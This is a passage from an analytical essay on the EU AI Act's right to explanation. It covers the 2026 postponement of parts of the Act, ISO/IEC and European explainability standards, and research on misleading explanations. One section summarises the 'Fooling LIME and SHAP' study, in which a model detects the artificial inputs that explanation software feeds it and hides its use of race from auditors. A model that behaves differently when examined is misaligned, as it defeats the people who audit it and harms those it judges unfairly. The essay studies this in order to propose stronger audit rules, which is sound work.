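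People who favour the right disagree about how much it adds. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR overshadows it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, takes a more ambitious view, arguing that the Court of Justice's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86 and that an explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the Act and complain to a regulator. BEUC warns that without official guidelines, the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

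The first part of BEUC's argument is persuasive, since the two laws use similar words for similar purposes. In the second part, BEUC hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or poor testing, but a letter that accurately explains one refusal usually can't do that, because it would require comparing many applicants.

### Application dates after the 2026 amendments

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that Article 13 will apply to listed uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. It will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is not among the postponed parts, so as the text is worded, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

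It's unclear what leaving Article 86 in force means in practice. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, along with other parts of the law. The amended law also exempts operators of systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption covers Article 86 too. A bank could then argue that it owes an applicant nothing under the article for a model it bought in 2026 and never redesigned. A court might answer that this reading defeats the purpose of leaving the article in force.

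The exemption is also broad for providers. According to the EU regulation, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market before the deadline can go on selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The GDPR right continues to apply throughout. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments took effect, so the GDPR may change too.

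### Definitions written by committee

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which expert committees write and companies can choose to follow. Internationally, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies, does this work. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way humans can understand. A note adds that an explanation is meant to answer the question "why?" without arguing that the result was the best one. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted the same vocabulary.

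This definition would leave most disputes about explanation unresolved. The standard does not specify who has to understand the explanation or what makes a factor important, which can depend on the reference point an analyst chooses. An engineer who produces a SHAP chart and a bank clerk who writes two plain sentences could both claim to satisfy it. A 2020 ISO/IEC report on testing AI had defined explainability as a level of understanding of how a system reached a result. The 2022 definition changed explainability from something that depends on what somebody has understood to a property of the system.

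ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) deals directly with explainability and interpretability. It describes the objectives that researchers, companies, policymakers, users and other groups may have, and the methods that could meet them. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when they think a full international standard would be premature or lacks the necessary agreement. It therefore includes several meanings of explanation without choosing among them. This makes it useful as a boundary object, since a developer and a regulator can both cite it, but they can't use it to decide whose explanation is adequate.

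The European standards carry more legal weight. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee has been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which would cover Article 13. The work is late, and the Commission named the lack of standards as an obstacle when it proposed the postponement in 2025. Legislators repeated the point in July 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026. To save time, the measures let small drafting groups finish delayed texts and allowed some standards to skip the final vote, which gives fewer people a chance to object.

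The presumption of conformity does not cover Article 86 or the GDPR. Even with a finished standard that settled what a bank can expect from its software supplier, courts and regulators would still decide what the bank owes its customer.

National standards bodies send the experts and cast the votes on both committees. In principle many people can take part, but the work is slow, technical and mostly unpaid, which favours those whose employers pay for their time. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, found that a little over half of the European committee members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, and about a tenth represented civil society. Consumer groups and trade unions can comment on drafts but have no vote of their own.

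The count doesn't show that companies got the wording they wanted, and a committee needs the knowledge of people who build these systems. But it resembles the problem that Klein and Kleinman found with asking participants who else matters. The people present can reach a real consensus on a definition, but refused applicants were probably not among them.

### When the party explaining has something to gain

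All these texts assume that a company can be made to give an honest explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by the computer scientist Sebastian Bordt and three colleagues, one of them a legal scholar, argues that honesty may not be enough. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in her own model, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. The CJEU's press release on CK's case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), stresses that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision, which makes most legal uses adversarial.

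Their argument runs as follows:

1. Post-hoc methods can give different explanations of the same decision, depending on the method, its settings and the data used for comparison.
2. For a complex model there is usually no agreed fact that makes one of these explanations the correct one.
3. A company can therefore pick the explanation that suits it best, and the recipient can't show that it is false.
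4. An outside examiner could test the explanation only with access to the model. With that access, the examiner could test the model directly and would hardly need the explanation.

Suppose a bank's model would have approved an applicant if she had owed 5,000 euros less, or if she had lived in another district, with everything else the same. Both counterfactuals are true, but the bank has an incentive to mention only the debt in its letter to her, because the district might lead her to suspect discrimination. Someone could rerun the model and confirm everything in the letter without learning that it left out the district.

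The argument is strong against a law that requires only *an* explanation. It is weaker against the Court of Justice's version, because a company that used CK's address without mentioning it would not have enabled her to understand which of her data it used. The fourth step also goes slightly too far, since an examiner with access to a model may still find an explanation useful as a hint about what to test. Bordt and his colleagues used explanation software and standard datasets to show what companies *could* do, but they did not show that lenders were doing it. The misleading information in CK's case might have been deliberate or just careless.

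A dishonest company could explain an unfair model with rules that make it look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches many sets of simple rules for ones that closely imitate an unfair model but treat two groups more equally than the model does. They found such rules when they tested the program on income and criminal-justice data.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
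|---|---|---|
| The bank's real model | 60 | 40 |
| The rules it publishes as an explanation | 50 | 50 |

The published rules could differ from the model on only ten men and ten women, matching 180 of its 200 decisions (90 per cent), yet those differences would remove the whole gap between the groups. An auditor who had only the rules would see equal treatment, but with the bank's real decisions as well, the auditor could find the gap by counting approvals, without any theory of explanation.

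Bail rules that leave out race, like those of Lakkaraju and Bastani, also misdescribe a model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Lakkaraju and colleagues built a model that made the explanation software itself produce misleading results. LIME and some versions of SHAP feed a model altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise these cases. Their model then used race to judge real defendants and a harmless input to judge the artificial ones. It discriminated against real defendants, while the explanations often pointed to the harmless input. An auditor who used standard software correctly could have been fooled.

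This takes deliberate fraud, which Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't require, and fraud carries legal risks. An employee might report it, or an investigator might read the code. An applicant with one letter has neither an employee's report nor an investigator's findings, and no critical audience to compare the letter with others.

### Standardising now or waiting

Ehsan and Riedl's argument against a single definition is partly an argument for waiting, and the history of the methods partly supports it. A standards committee might reasonably have recommended guided backpropagation in 2016, but its heat maps failed Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test two years later. If companies had already bought software and trained auditors to produce such maps, they would have had reasons to defend the maps. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is slow for this field.

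But waiting lets others settle the question. Banks need to send letters in the meantime, and their software suppliers decide what the default chart looks like. A committee may end up approving whatever is already installed. The exemption for existing systems adds to this by rewarding companies that put a model on the market before December 2027 and then leave its design alone.

The delay also hurts claimants. CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still deciding what CK was entitled to receive. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the postponement extends the period before important safeguards apply, and attributes it to intense pressure from industry, Germany and sympathetic politicians. Legislators said they postponed because standards and national authorities were late. Both accounts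 could be right, since companies that want more time can point to a missing standard. People refused by a fully automated system keep their GDPR right, so they lose less than people whose cases a loan officer briefly handled.

A standard could avoid part of the dilemma by regulating how companies explain decisions while leaving the choice of method to them. It could require a bank to fix its method, settings and reference point before it sees an application, to keep the version of the model that made each decision, and to let a regulator rerun it. The first rule would limit the choice that Bordt and colleagues worry about, although a bank could still commit in advance to a method that makes its model look good. The other two would let a regulator compare explanations with real decisions, which is how an auditor would catch the invented bank. Whichever definition of explanation the Austrian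 authority preferred, these two rules would also have let it find out why a customer with apparently very good credit was refused a ten-euro phone contract.
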